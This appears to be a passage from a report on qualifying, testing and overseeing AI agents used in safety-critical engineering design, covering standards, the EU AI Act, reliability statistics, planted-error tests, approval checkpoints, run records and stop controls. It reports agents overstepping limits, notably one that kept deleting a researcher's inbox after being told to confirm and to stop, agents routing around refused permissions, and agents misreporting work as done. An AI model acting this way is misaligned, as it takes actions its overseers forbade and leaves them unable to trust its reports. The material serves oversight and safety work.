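Aviation's software rules depend on tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it and back again. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that this traceability assumes deterministic behaviour, which neural networks lack. No document specifies the model's weights, and engineers can't confirm a result by repeating the test, because the answer may change. The argument is about AI systems in general, but it applies equally to an agent used as a tool.

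Frequent updates make qualification harder. *ESBMC*, which concerns a conventional program, warns that each release that changes the tool's capabilities may require requalification. The GKN researchers used three of Anthropic's models before they had an agent satisfactory to them. A record of earlier use also loses much of its value when the supplier replaces the model.

There is a reasonable case that an agent could be qualified even though its output varies between runs. ISO 26262 rates a tool by what its errors could do and whether they would be detected, and neither rating requires identical output every time. Qualification by testing doesn't have to cover every possible input. In *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, a limited set of tests was enough to qualify an existing verification tool. A company could keep one version of the model, restrict it to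 one job and test it on that job many times. Companies also let human engineers write requirements, though their answers vary too. But the agent would need many more test runs than a deterministic tool, because one successful run shows only that the agent can handle an input, not that it always will.

Another approach is to leave the agent unqualified and qualify the tools and checks around it. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) proposes this for the European Train Control System, which supervises train speeds using track data. A language model plans the work, a formal checker tests the data against written rules, and an engineer confirms the outcome. A log pairs each of the model's proposals with the checker's result, as evidence for EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. The model's unpredictability then does little harm, as long as the checker's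 rules cover its mistakes.

The paper acknowledges several ways this could fail. The checker can't catch a type of error that no formalised rule covers, and a wrong rule lets errors through. The model's abilities may also drift, and text entered by an engineer may contain instructions that mislead it. Another weakness is that a language model helped turn the railway specifications into the catalogue of 147 rules, so the same misreading could appear both in a proposal and in the rule meant to reject it. The paper leaves the review of the rules to people.

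Pradas-Gómez and colleagues also focus on the system around the agent. Their requirements include recording the versions of the model, prompts and tools for every run, so that engineers can reproduce a result or find out why it differs. Every file must be traceable to the step that created it, with timestamps and checksums (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed).

Siddique wants to replace tool qualification with workflow qualification for a different reason, the effect of AI output on the people who read it. An assessor would ask whether people or the AI produced the first version of each analysis. If the AI did, the assessor would request evidence that it performs well enough on comparable tasks and ask how many of the safety claims came from it with only light editing. The company would need to have kept records to answer these questions.

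The workflow approach is the more convincing one where software can check the agent's output against something independent, as with track data or unit conversions. It is much less convincing for wording requirements or finding hazards, where the only check is often a person's review. For those tasks, a company would also need evidence of how often the agent itself makes mistakes.

### Rules for AI in the product and AI in the design office

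Most new rules on AI and safety concern AI that runs inside a product, such as a camera system that detects pedestrians. A design agent is used to develop the product instead, but its mistakes can still end up in it. Companies should therefore check which kind of AI a document covers before relying on it.

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers AI that forms part of a road vehicle, and it includes guidance on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems. A supplier therefore couldn't use it to justify an agent that only edits requirements.

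DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1 of ISO/IEC TS 22440, lists the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions" separately from AI inside such functions. In June 2026, ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety applications, described the document as a draft with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Siddique criticises the appendix for assuming a single workflow, in which the AI generates and a person reviews. The comment period for Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Until the final version appears, companies have only the earlier technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which also covers AI used in design but describes methods and risks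 without setting requirements.

EASA has no binding rules on AI yet. In November 2025, it proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). They cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leave generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025). Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the specifications to particular fields of aviation.

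EASA also published a draft of its latest guidance in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a person may not be present during the operation. Design tools are handled separately from the rulemaking, in a line of work that Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists as "trustworthy AI tools". Industry committees are preparing a standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, with publication planned for December 2026.

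### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop the system. An engineer supervising an agent would benefit from all of this, but the Act probably doesn't require it for a design tool.

AI connected with regulated products falls into the high-risk category if it is itself such a product or a "safety component" of one, and the law on that product requires an outside assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a safety component as something that is, or is meant to be, part of the product. Examples include an AI that stops a robot when a person comes near and one that controls a lift's doors. An agent that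 helped to design the lift doesn't fit this description because it isn't part of the lift.

This is an inference, because the guidelines don't mention design tools. The definition of a safety component also includes one whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons", as a design agent's failure might, but it still refers to a component of a product. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft guidelines also cover agents that coordinate linked actions, but only where the actions serve a high-risk purpose. The European Commission (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

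Article 14 of the EU AI Act often doesn't apply directly, even to AI inside a product. For products such as aircraft and cars, EU lawmakers left the detailed requirements to each industry's own legislation. EASA's proposed specifications would bring the Act's requirements into aviation. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law moved machinery into the same group as aircraft and cars in July 2026.

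The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another delay, because the new dates don't depend on when technical standards are ready.

The employment rules could apply to an engineering company's AI agents in ways it doesn't expect. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) includes tools for allocating tasks and monitoring performance among its examples of systems that may be high-risk. An agent that only runs a stress analysis wouldn't qualify, but one that also assigns reviews to engineers based on their past performance might, even if a manager formally approves each decision.

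### Who answers for the result

None of these rules lets a company pass responsibility to an agent. In aviation, a company applying for design approval must declare that the design meets the requirements. At European design organisations, someone other than the author must also verify the evidence. Suppliers such as GKN contribute to that evidence, and Pradas-Gómez and colleagues keep GKN's routine of having a named engineer sign off the work when it is done with an agent.

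In the United States, state licensing laws also make engineers personally responsible for the work they seal. A licensed engineer may seal work only if they prepared it or were in "responsible charge" of it. The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which states can adapt, defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision". The concept comes from supervising junior staff, whom an engineer can question about what they did and why. An agent can also explain its work when asked, but the explanation may not match how it reached the result.

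Many engineers who design cars, aircraft and medical devices don't need a licence, because most states exempt employees of manufacturers. Their employer is responsible for the product, and their duties come from their contract and the company's procedures. Responsible charge therefore matters most for bridges, buildings and public works.

The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American professional body, considered a case in which an engineer used AI to draft a report on contaminated groundwater and then to help prepare design documents for the site. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the design documents only a cursory review. The client found that some dimensions didn't line up and that safety features required by local regulations were missing. The board found that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to review the design properly,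 though it did not object to AI drafting tools as such.

That case was easy to judge because the engineer had barely looked at the design. A harder case would be an engineer who spent a day on an agent's analysis, read the plan and the main results, and missed one wrong conversion among hundreds of steps. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks regulators to consider whether the person's expected role is realistic. Neither the model law nor the ethics board's opinion specifies how much of an agent's work an engineer must inspect, so licensing boards and courts may have to decide that after something goes wrong.

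## How much testing does an agent need before a design depends on it?

An agent's output can vary between runs, so a company that wants to rely on one has to decide how many times to repeat each test as well as which situations to test. Both decisions affect how much the company can conclude from the results.

### What a test case contains

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues divide a test case into three parts. The design environment is everything the agent works with: its standing instructions, the engineer's request, the tools and the documents. The acceptance criteria describe a correct outcome in numbers, words or both. The evaluation method is how one checks whether a run met those criteria. Software can compare the output with reference values, or an expert or a language model can assess it.

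For GKN's load delivery, a criterion might be that every force matches the reference to within 0.1 percent. Leaving out the factor of 1.04 makes the x forces 3.8 percent too low, so a test that allowed a 5 percent error would pass an agent that made this mistake.

A company can find such weak tests by running them on answers it already knows are right or wrong. *SWE-Gate* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, includes a task only if the original program passes its test and a version with a planted bug fails it. Without this check, mistakes in test cases can survive for years. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known benchmark because other researchers had found errors in them, including wrong reference answers.

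Some test cases should have no solution, so that the right response is to stop or ask a question. These need their own score, because an agent that always stopped would pass all of them. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, separates tasks where the agent should go ahead from those where it should change course or stop. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, made the right decisions in all three attempts on 31 percent of the tasks where it should have gone ahead, but on none of the 18 where it should have changed course.

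### What ten passes can prove

The usual measure of repeatability is pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for customer-service agents. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k independent runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent has a probability p of succeeding in each run of one task, then:

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time has only a 35 percent chance of passing ten runs in a row. The probability that all k runs succeed is called pass^k. The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is useful when somebody can easily recognise the right answer among several. An engineer who intends to use the first answer needs pass^k.

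Rabanser and colleagues turned off the random selection of tokens wherever the model allowed it, but agents still often failed tasks that they had solved in another run. Possible causes include tiny rounding differences in the hardware.

In a real test, p is unknown and the company sees only the results. Suppose the agent passes all k runs. An agent with a low p could have done this by luck, with probability pᵏ. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a result less than 5 percent of the time. The lowest value that remains satisfies pᵏ = 0.05, which gives:

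p = 0.05^(1/k)

This is the lowest success rate consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence:

| Runs, all passed | Success rate supported |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues compare these figures with the way aerospace engineers set strength values for materials. At least 90 percent of a material will exceed its "B-basis" strength, and at least 99 percent will exceed its "A-basis" strength, both with 95 percent confidence. An agent would need 29 straight passes to match the B-basis standard and 299 to match the A-basis. But they recommend three runs during development and at least ten before deployment, with more for critical tasks, so their minimum for deployment is below both standards.

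Their own agent passed all ten trials, which supports a success rate of at least 74 percent with 95 percent confidence. The true rate may well be much higher, but ten trials are too few to show it.

The calculation works only if the company fixes the number of runs in advance and counts every one. A team that keeps testing until it gets 29 passes in a row will eventually get them, even with a mediocre agent. With one failure, it takes 46 runs in total to support a 90 percent success rate.

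### Repeating one scenario

Even 299 passes on the GKN delivery would show only that the agent handles that delivery reliably. Repeats measure how much the agent varies from run to run, not how it would handle a delivery with a missing load case or two contradictory procedures. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't extend to other scenarios, instructions, tools or documents. They had also fixed the agent's earlier failures on this same scenario, so the ten runs didn't test it on unfamiliar material.

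Results from other fields suggest that success on one task is a poor guide to the next. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran current models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58 percent of all runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would almost never have passed the same task all 20 times, but it did so on 47 percent of the tasks. It must therefore have been very reliable on some tasks and failed most runs on others.

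Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula that separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If a company tests M scenarios N times each, the variance of the average success rate is:

Var = (τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)] / N) / M

Here ρ is the agent's true success rate on a scenario, E is the average over scenarios, and τ is the standard deviation of ρ between scenarios. Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra scenarios reduce both.

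Suppose a company can afford 200 runs, and the agent's success rate averages 80 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between scenarios. The formula gives these standard errors:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 points |
| 20 | 10 | 5 points |
| 200 | 1 | 3 points |

Running many scenarios once each gives the best estimate of the agent's average performance, but it can't show which scenarios the agent handles unreliably. A sensible compromise is to run many scenarios a few times each, and to repeat many times only those where a mistake would be dangerous.

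The formula also holds only if the scenarios are a random sample of the company's work, and a list written by its engineers won't be. The engineers may, for example, word every request carefully. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models handled tool failures well but did worse when given the same instructions in different words. Each scenario should therefore come in several wordings, including the hurried ones people really type.

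### Where the right answer comes from

A test is only as reliable as its reference answer. In the preprint, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues took the reference from an engineer's session with the agent. If the agent had misread the company's procedure the same way in that session and in the ten test runs, all eleven outputs would have agreed, and only a company expert's check could have caught the error.

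The study also used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, as the agent and as the judge of its scripts, so the judge could repeat the agent's misreadings. The journal version acknowledges that a judge from the same model family may favour answers like its own.

Using ordinary software to compare the numbers removes the judge's leniency. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a deterministic checker found all 553 faults that the researchers had planted in recorded evidence for research claims. Language models given the same evidence found about 60 percent. Neither the checker nor the models raised a false alarm on 19 valid examples. The test covered only two papers and one engineering program, and a checker can do this well only where somebody has written down exactly what to check. In the GKN preprint, a software comparison could not have revealed a mistake in the reference itself.

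The expert's own answers and manual review in the journal version are an improvement, because an expert can notice when the agent reached the right loads by a wrong method that would fail on the next delivery. Comparing only the final values would miss this. The strongest arrangement would be for an expert to work out the reference answers without seeing any of the agent's output, software to compare the numbers, and people to read a sample of the logs.

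### Running the agent alongside existing work

Engineers tend to write test cases around difficulties they already know about. To find others, a company can run the agent in "shadow mode", where it does real jobs alongside the existing process but the company uses only the people's results.

O'Leary and Ledford recommend starting this way in INCOSE's *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026). Their system recommends merging data names that match. To test it, they suggest collecting 200 to 500 cases for which a person has recorded the right answer, and setting the targets beforehand. A target counts as met only if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval is above it.

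This rule makes a large difference in small pilots. Suppose 45 of 50 recommended merges are right, a precision of 90 percent. The exact two-sided 95 percent interval runs from 78.2 to 96.7 percent, so the pilot does not establish even the 80 percent that O'Leary and Ledford set as a minimum. If 180 of 200 are right, the precision is the same, but the lower end of the interval rises to 85.0 percent, which is above that minimum. To establish their preferred 90 percent with 200 merges, the system would have to get about 190 right.

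A two-sided interval allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end, while the pass^k calculation puts the whole 5 percent at the lower end. With that one-sided method, 45 out of 50 gives a lower bound of 80.1 percent, which just meets the minimum. The company should therefore choose the type of interval before it sees the results.

Precision counts only the merges that the system recommends, so if it recommends merging a quarter of the pairs, 200 labelled cases provide only 50 for measuring precision. A system can also raise its precision by declining to answer hard cases, so O'Leary and Ledford also measure how often it answers.

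They would accept a pilot in which analysts review the system's recommendations instead of working separately. This saves time, but the labels are less reliable if analysts see the system's answer first. Their targets also suit a system in which an analyst can reject any merge. An agent that prepares loads for an engine part would need to meet much higher targets.

### Planting errors

A pilot project may not include the errors that matter most. If a manufacturer sends loads in the wrong units once in 1,000 deliveries, a pilot covering 500 deliveries has only a 39 percent chance of including such an error. The company testing the agent can instead plant the error and see whether the agent notices.

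Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, did this with an engineering specification. Agents followed a detailed written guide to build a simulation of an electrode that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. The researchers planted one error in each of four copies of the guide and gave them to Claude Opus 4.8 without saying what they had changed:

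| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Reversed sign in a boundary condition | Agent found it unaided |
| Wrong unit in a formula | Agent found it unaided |
| Missing term in a conservation law | Agent found it after a hint |
| Missing correction for diffusion through a porous material | Agent never found it |

The agent did best where the guide was inconsistent, as when the reversed sign conflicted with an equation elsewhere in the document. However, the researchers had removed the porous-material correction from every statement, example and derived number, so nothing in the text looked wrong. One diagnostic value was at the edge of its expected range, but the agent explained it away.

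The finished simulation still matched the laboratory measurements, because a later step adjusted other parameters to fit them. One of those parameters ended up 41 percent below its value in every other build. Castro and colleagues conclude that finding this kind of error requires an outside reference, such as an independently built simulation or a measurement that nobody used in the fitting.

The study tested each error only once, so it doesn't show how often agents catch such mistakes. But it suggests how to plant them. If a company changes the units in a load file but leaves the old units in the covering note, the test is easier than a real delivery in which both are wrong.

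Tests with planted errors also need clean cases, or an agent that flags every case will get a perfect score. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) used 15 unmodified batches of data alongside the faulty ones. Some of the unmodified batches contained genuine oddities that made them look faulty. The researchers also developed the agent's instructions on one pool of files and reported results from another.

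A company can test how far an error spreads by introducing one partway through a job. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes replacing one input to a tool with a wrong value that still has a valid form, then comparing the outcome with a clean run of the same task. With the GKN agent, a tester could change the factor from 1.04 to 1.004 in one call and see whether any later step exposes the error.

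The same method can measure the people and software that check an agent's work. A car supplier rating how well its checks detect an agent's errors under ISO 26262 could plant errors among the agent's edits and count how many the reviewers find. To support a detection rate of 99 percent, the reviewers would have to find 299 planted errors without missing any, and the result would apply only to the kinds of errors planted.

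Severe failures need a separate count, even when they are rare. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent can still have a high average.

### Testing again after a change

All these results apply to one configuration. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues would rerun the tests after any change to the model, its instructions, the tools or the company's documents.

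Testing is still necessary when a model's average improves, because the model can get worse at individual tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after additional training on the business tasks. Its average success rate rose in all five areas of business, but the model scored lower on 126 of the 507 tasks. Some of those drops were probably due to chance, but a company that depended on one of those tasks would want to know before switching to the new version.

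Newer models are not always more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released in the 24 months to mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent from run to run as larger ones.

Small changes to the instructions can matter as much as a new model. O'Leary and Ledford's system at first matched none of 12 pairs of data names that meant the same thing but came from different kinds of source, such as an email and a database. After they added to the instructions that a different source doesn't imply a different meaning, it matched 10. A change that helps this much on one kind of case could easily do harm on another, for example by merging names that should stay separate.

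Some changes happen without anyone in the company choosing them. A supplier may withdraw a model, or a manufacturer may change the layout of the data it delivers. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also recommend repeating tests over time.

With 300 scenarios and ten runs of each, every full retest takes 3,000 runs, so software has to judge most of them. The company also needs a supply of new scenarios, because once a team has used a failed scenario to improve the agent, passing it no longer shows that the agent can handle something unfamiliar.

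## Which checks should people and software keep while agents work?

An agent that has passed its tests will still make mistakes on live jobs, so people and software have to catch them as it works. In the turbine rear structure example, suppose the company lets an agent carry out the whole design change. The agent reads the manufacturer's new loads, updates the requirement in the system model, converts the load file, runs the stress simulation and drafts changes to the hazard analysis. The table lists seven checks in the order they would apply.

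| Check | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Edits to approved files, unwanted messages | Bad work inside the permitted folder | Set-up, and delays when the agent lacks a file it needs |
| Approval of the plan | Missing steps, outdated procedures | Mistakes in carrying out a good plan | Usually under an hour |
| Confirmation of assumptions and units | Misread units, doubtful defaults | Assumptions that nobody lists | Time to trace each value, sometimes a call to the manufacturer |
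| Automatic consistency checks | Wrong ratios, names and totals | Errors on both sides of a comparison | Writing and updating the rules |
| Independent recalculation | Large errors in scripts, models and meshes | Small errors, wrong source data | Hours or days |
| Human-first hazard analysis | Hazards missing from the agent's draft | Hazards that nobody thinks of | The full time of an ordinary analysis |
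| Sign-off | Gaps in the evidence, unresolved warnings | Errors that left no trace in the record | A senior engineer's attention |

### Before the agent starts

An agent may do something even after being told not to. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. An agent can't delete messages if its account doesn't have permission to delete them.

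For the turbine change, the agent needs to read the load delivery, the procedure and the previous analysis, and to write only to a new folder and a separate branch of the system model. It doesn't need an email account. The same limits have to apply to any script the agent writes, or it could use one to change files it can't edit directly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another route when a person refuses permission. They can also go beyond the task while staying within their permissions.

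Companies should probably set these limits by hand. Yan tested a language model that classified tools by what they could do, using only their names, descriptions and declared inputs. On 100 unfamiliar tools, it matched people's labels for the main type of action 90 percent of the time, but it got the full set of actions right for only 69 percent. Yan chose many of the tools because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, so the model may do better on ordinary tools.

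Next, the engineer approves a plan. Rouleau and Ghidella describe this step in *The hidden friction in AI-assisted Engineering*, where an agent modeled how a car's disc brakes heat up. The agent first wrote out its assumptions, interfaces, equations, parameters and tests, and it built the model only after several rounds of revision. An engineer can read such a plan much faster than a finished model. But the agent also derived the tests from the plan's assumptions, so a model built on a wrong assumption that the engineer missed could still pass. Both work for MathWorks, which sells the software, and they don't report how many errors the reviews caught.

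A reviewer of the turbine plan should look mainly for omissions. For example, if the plan keeps the old mesh, it should include the reason the mesh is fine enough for the new loads.

### Checking the numbers

Before the simulation runs, the engineer confirms a table of inputs like the one Madachy's assistants produce. Each row needs a value, a unit and a source, and the table should list assumptions, such as whether the loads already include a safety factor. Marking the values the model itself supplied would help, because those deserve the most attention.

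A figure in INCOSE's magazine showing Madachy's reliability tool lists 200 hours between generator failures, but the results beside it correspond to 2,000 hours. Somebody probably mistyped the number while preparing the figure. With 200 hours, the power plant's chance of failing during the five-day mission would be about 9 percent instead of 0.02 percent. Anyone who reran the calculation from the printed inputs would notice the mismatch at once.

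Ordinary software can then check the converted loads. The raw file is in pounds-force and one pound-force is 4.448 newtons, so each force in the x direction should grow by a factor of:

4.448 × 1.04 = 4.626

The other forces should grow by a factor of 4.448. If the agent omits the correction, the x forces also grow by a factor of 4.448, and the software stops the job. The check takes seconds, but an engineer has to enter the correction factor, 1.04, from the manufacturer's message. If the software takes it from the agent's notes instead, the check will accept a wrong value whenever the notes contain one.

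An independent recalculation catches other errors. An engineer takes one or two load cases from the manufacturer's original file and estimates the stress by hand or with a different program, without using the agent's script. A hand estimate can reveal a badly chosen mesh, which the ratio check can't. It can't replace the ratio check, though, because an estimate accurate to about 10 percent would expose a units error but not a missing 4 percent. At least one case should be one the agent did not rank as critical, since the wall that failed on Sleipner A was not on the software's list.

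Recalculation is better supported by evidence than most of the other checks. The Sleipner engineers relied on hand methods for their replacement design, and Castro and colleagues concluded that only an outside reference could expose the error their agent never found. A second agent is a poor substitute if it runs on a similar model, because Reid and colleagues warn that it may have the same weaknesses.

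### Hazards and the signature

The safety engineers should list the affected hazards themselves before they open the agent's draft, then check the draft for any they missed. The evidence for this order is thin, since it comes mainly from Siddique's model, but it is a sensible precaution where a missed hazard could kill someone. The engineers can start when the change arrives, while the agent prepares the loads, so their analysis need not delay the project, although this order saves them little time.

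The person who signs can't repeat all this work. They can confirm that each check took place, that somebody other than the agent did the recalculation, and that no warning remains open. They should also pick a few numbers themselves and trace them back to the original file. No trial has measured how many agent errors sign-off catches.

### What the record should contain

To trace a stress value back to the load file, the signer needs a record that ordinary software writes during the run. It should contain:

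- the versions of the model, its instructions and every tool
- the input files, with checksums
- each tool call, with its arguments, its output and any error messages
- the scripts the agent wrote, saved next to the files they read and produced
- the assumptions, and who confirmed them

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues ask for most of this, and Madachy adds the exact request sent to each calculation tool. A complete record of a long job may contain thousands of entries. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier, and suggests highlighting important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources the agent used.

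The agent's own summary can't replace this record, because it may list the 1.04 factor as applied when the script contains no such line. ChatGPT similarly wrongly told Thomas that it had followed the STPA handbook. The model's working notes can still help engineers find places to check, but the evidence is the output and the script, which they can run again.

The record of which model version answered is hard to verify, because a company that uses a model over the internet has to take the supplier's word for it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds. Producing it takes about 72 times as much computation per processor as running the model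 normally, which is too much for every call, though a company might one day use it for spot checks. The proof would identify the model without showing whether the reply was correct.

### How often should people approve?

The company also has to decide when the agent must wait for a person. In Yan's experiment, requiring approval for every step worked best, but not well. Yan asked 113 people without a professional software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of everyday tasks. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the participants had asked for.

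People who approved each action let through about 40 percent of the excessive ones. A language model that reviewed the actions let through about 46 percent. A third group, who set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action, let through about 60 percent. These participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions they were asked about. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but fewer interruptions did not make people more careful.

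Eighteen requests are very few compared with a long engineering job. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when a reviewer gets tired. In one version, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (n − 25))

Here r is the probability that the reviewer judges request n correctly, for n above 25. It falls to 60 percent by the 45th request and stays at 20 percent from the 65th. When all 125 actions went to the reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. When software sent the reviewer only the 64 percent of actions it rated riskiest, 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through, even though some of them never reached the reviewer.

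This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has measured how quickly they do with agents. The simulation also starts with a perfect reviewer, and Yan's participants were clearly not perfect. Its useful point is that each request about a harmless action uses up attention that the reviewer may need later for a dangerous one.

Reports from users suggest that many stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the users had approved actions automatically, some to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed too little for anyone to judge. Because all the reports involve harm, they can't show how often review prevents it.

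A request to run a script called "convert_loads.py" has the same problem, because it doesn't show the factor of 1.04 inside the script. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the consequences may also depend on something outside the request. For example, saving a file in a shared folder is harmless unless another program picks up everything in that folder overnight. The engineer also has a job to finish while judging these requests, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) identifies this double role as a difficulty in itself.

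| When people approve | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | Short jobs, or engineers learning a task | Acceptance becomes routine, and each request shows only a fragment |
| Set points | Long jobs with clear stages | An error can spread until the next point |
| Only at the end | Work that is cheap to discard and easy to check | Later results already depend on the error, and people want to keep finished work |

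The two GKN engineers supervised agents in different ways and both got correct results, so trials on engineering tasks don't show which style is better. People may change style as they gain experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

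A company can choose its approval points by asking how much harm an undetected error could do, whether people can undo the action before anyone relies on it, and whether an independent check exists. Converting loads is safety-critical, but it needs no separate approval because the agent works on a copy and software can check the result. Merging a change into the shared system model needs approval because, although the software can reverse the merge, another team may already have spent a week building on the change. Sending loads to another company also needs approval immediately beforehand, because nobody can be sure of recalling them.

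When the possible harm is severe and no independent check exists, as with a list of hazards, approving the agent's work is not enough, and people should do the work themselves first. The turbine change would then need about five approvals: the plan, the input table, the merge, any release to another company and the final signature. Each approval request should show what the action would do and whether people can undo it.

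### Replacing some reading with proof

Engineers can also save attention by reading less code. For some programs, an agent can write a formal proof that the code has a stated property, and a small program called a kernel checks every logical step. People then have to read the property and trust the kernel, but they don't have to read the proof.

Mathematicians already rely on independent checks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic researcher found with Claude in November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Recalculating a result by a different method protects against errors for the same reason.

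Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the idea to ordinary software in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from the libraries' fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes, rather than only the inputs a fuzz test happens to try.

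EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and showed that programs built from 239 fuzz tests would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time on a particular type of chip, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of the Linux operating system. They don't rule out other kinds of bug.

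A load converter that left out the 1.04 factor would satisfy a proof like these, because it wouldn't crash. The company could ask for proof of a stronger property, such as that every x force in the output is 4.626 times the force in the input. Nobody would then need to read the script's arithmetic, and the proof would cover any later delivery that needed the same conversion. But no proof could show that 1.04 was the factor the manufacturer wanted. Similarly, the controller in the earlier brake example could be proved to switch to its backup within 500 milliseconds and still be ten times too slow.

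The formal property can also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe an AI that had to translate a deliberately false statement: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. Similarly, a property that begins "for every load file in SI units" would hold without testing anything if the manufacturer delivered only imperial files.

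Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, which benefits if customers worry about this, but they also cite research by others. In one study they cite, 89.5 percent of the mathematical statements an agent translated were formally valid, but only 60.5 percent had the intended meaning.

Stating the requirement correctly also helps AI find errors. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs. When it had to infer from the code what the program should do, code review found 11 bugs and informal proofs found 8. When researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke, code review found 20 and informal proofs found all 21. The supplied rule also strongly hinted at where to look, so a company that hands over a long list of requirements should expect a smaller gain. Somebody also has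 to write that list, and Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

### Stopping the agent and working without it

When a check raises an alarm, somebody has to be able to stop the job. The researcher in Yan's account asked her agent to stop, and it didn't. A reliable stop control therefore has to work on the software around the agent. It should end the agent's program, withdraw its write access and cancel any simulations it has started, which could otherwise keep running on the supercomputer. The automatic checks should be able to trigger this control, and so should any engineer on the project, without asking a manager, because a false alarm usually wastes hours while a wrong load case may do much more harm.

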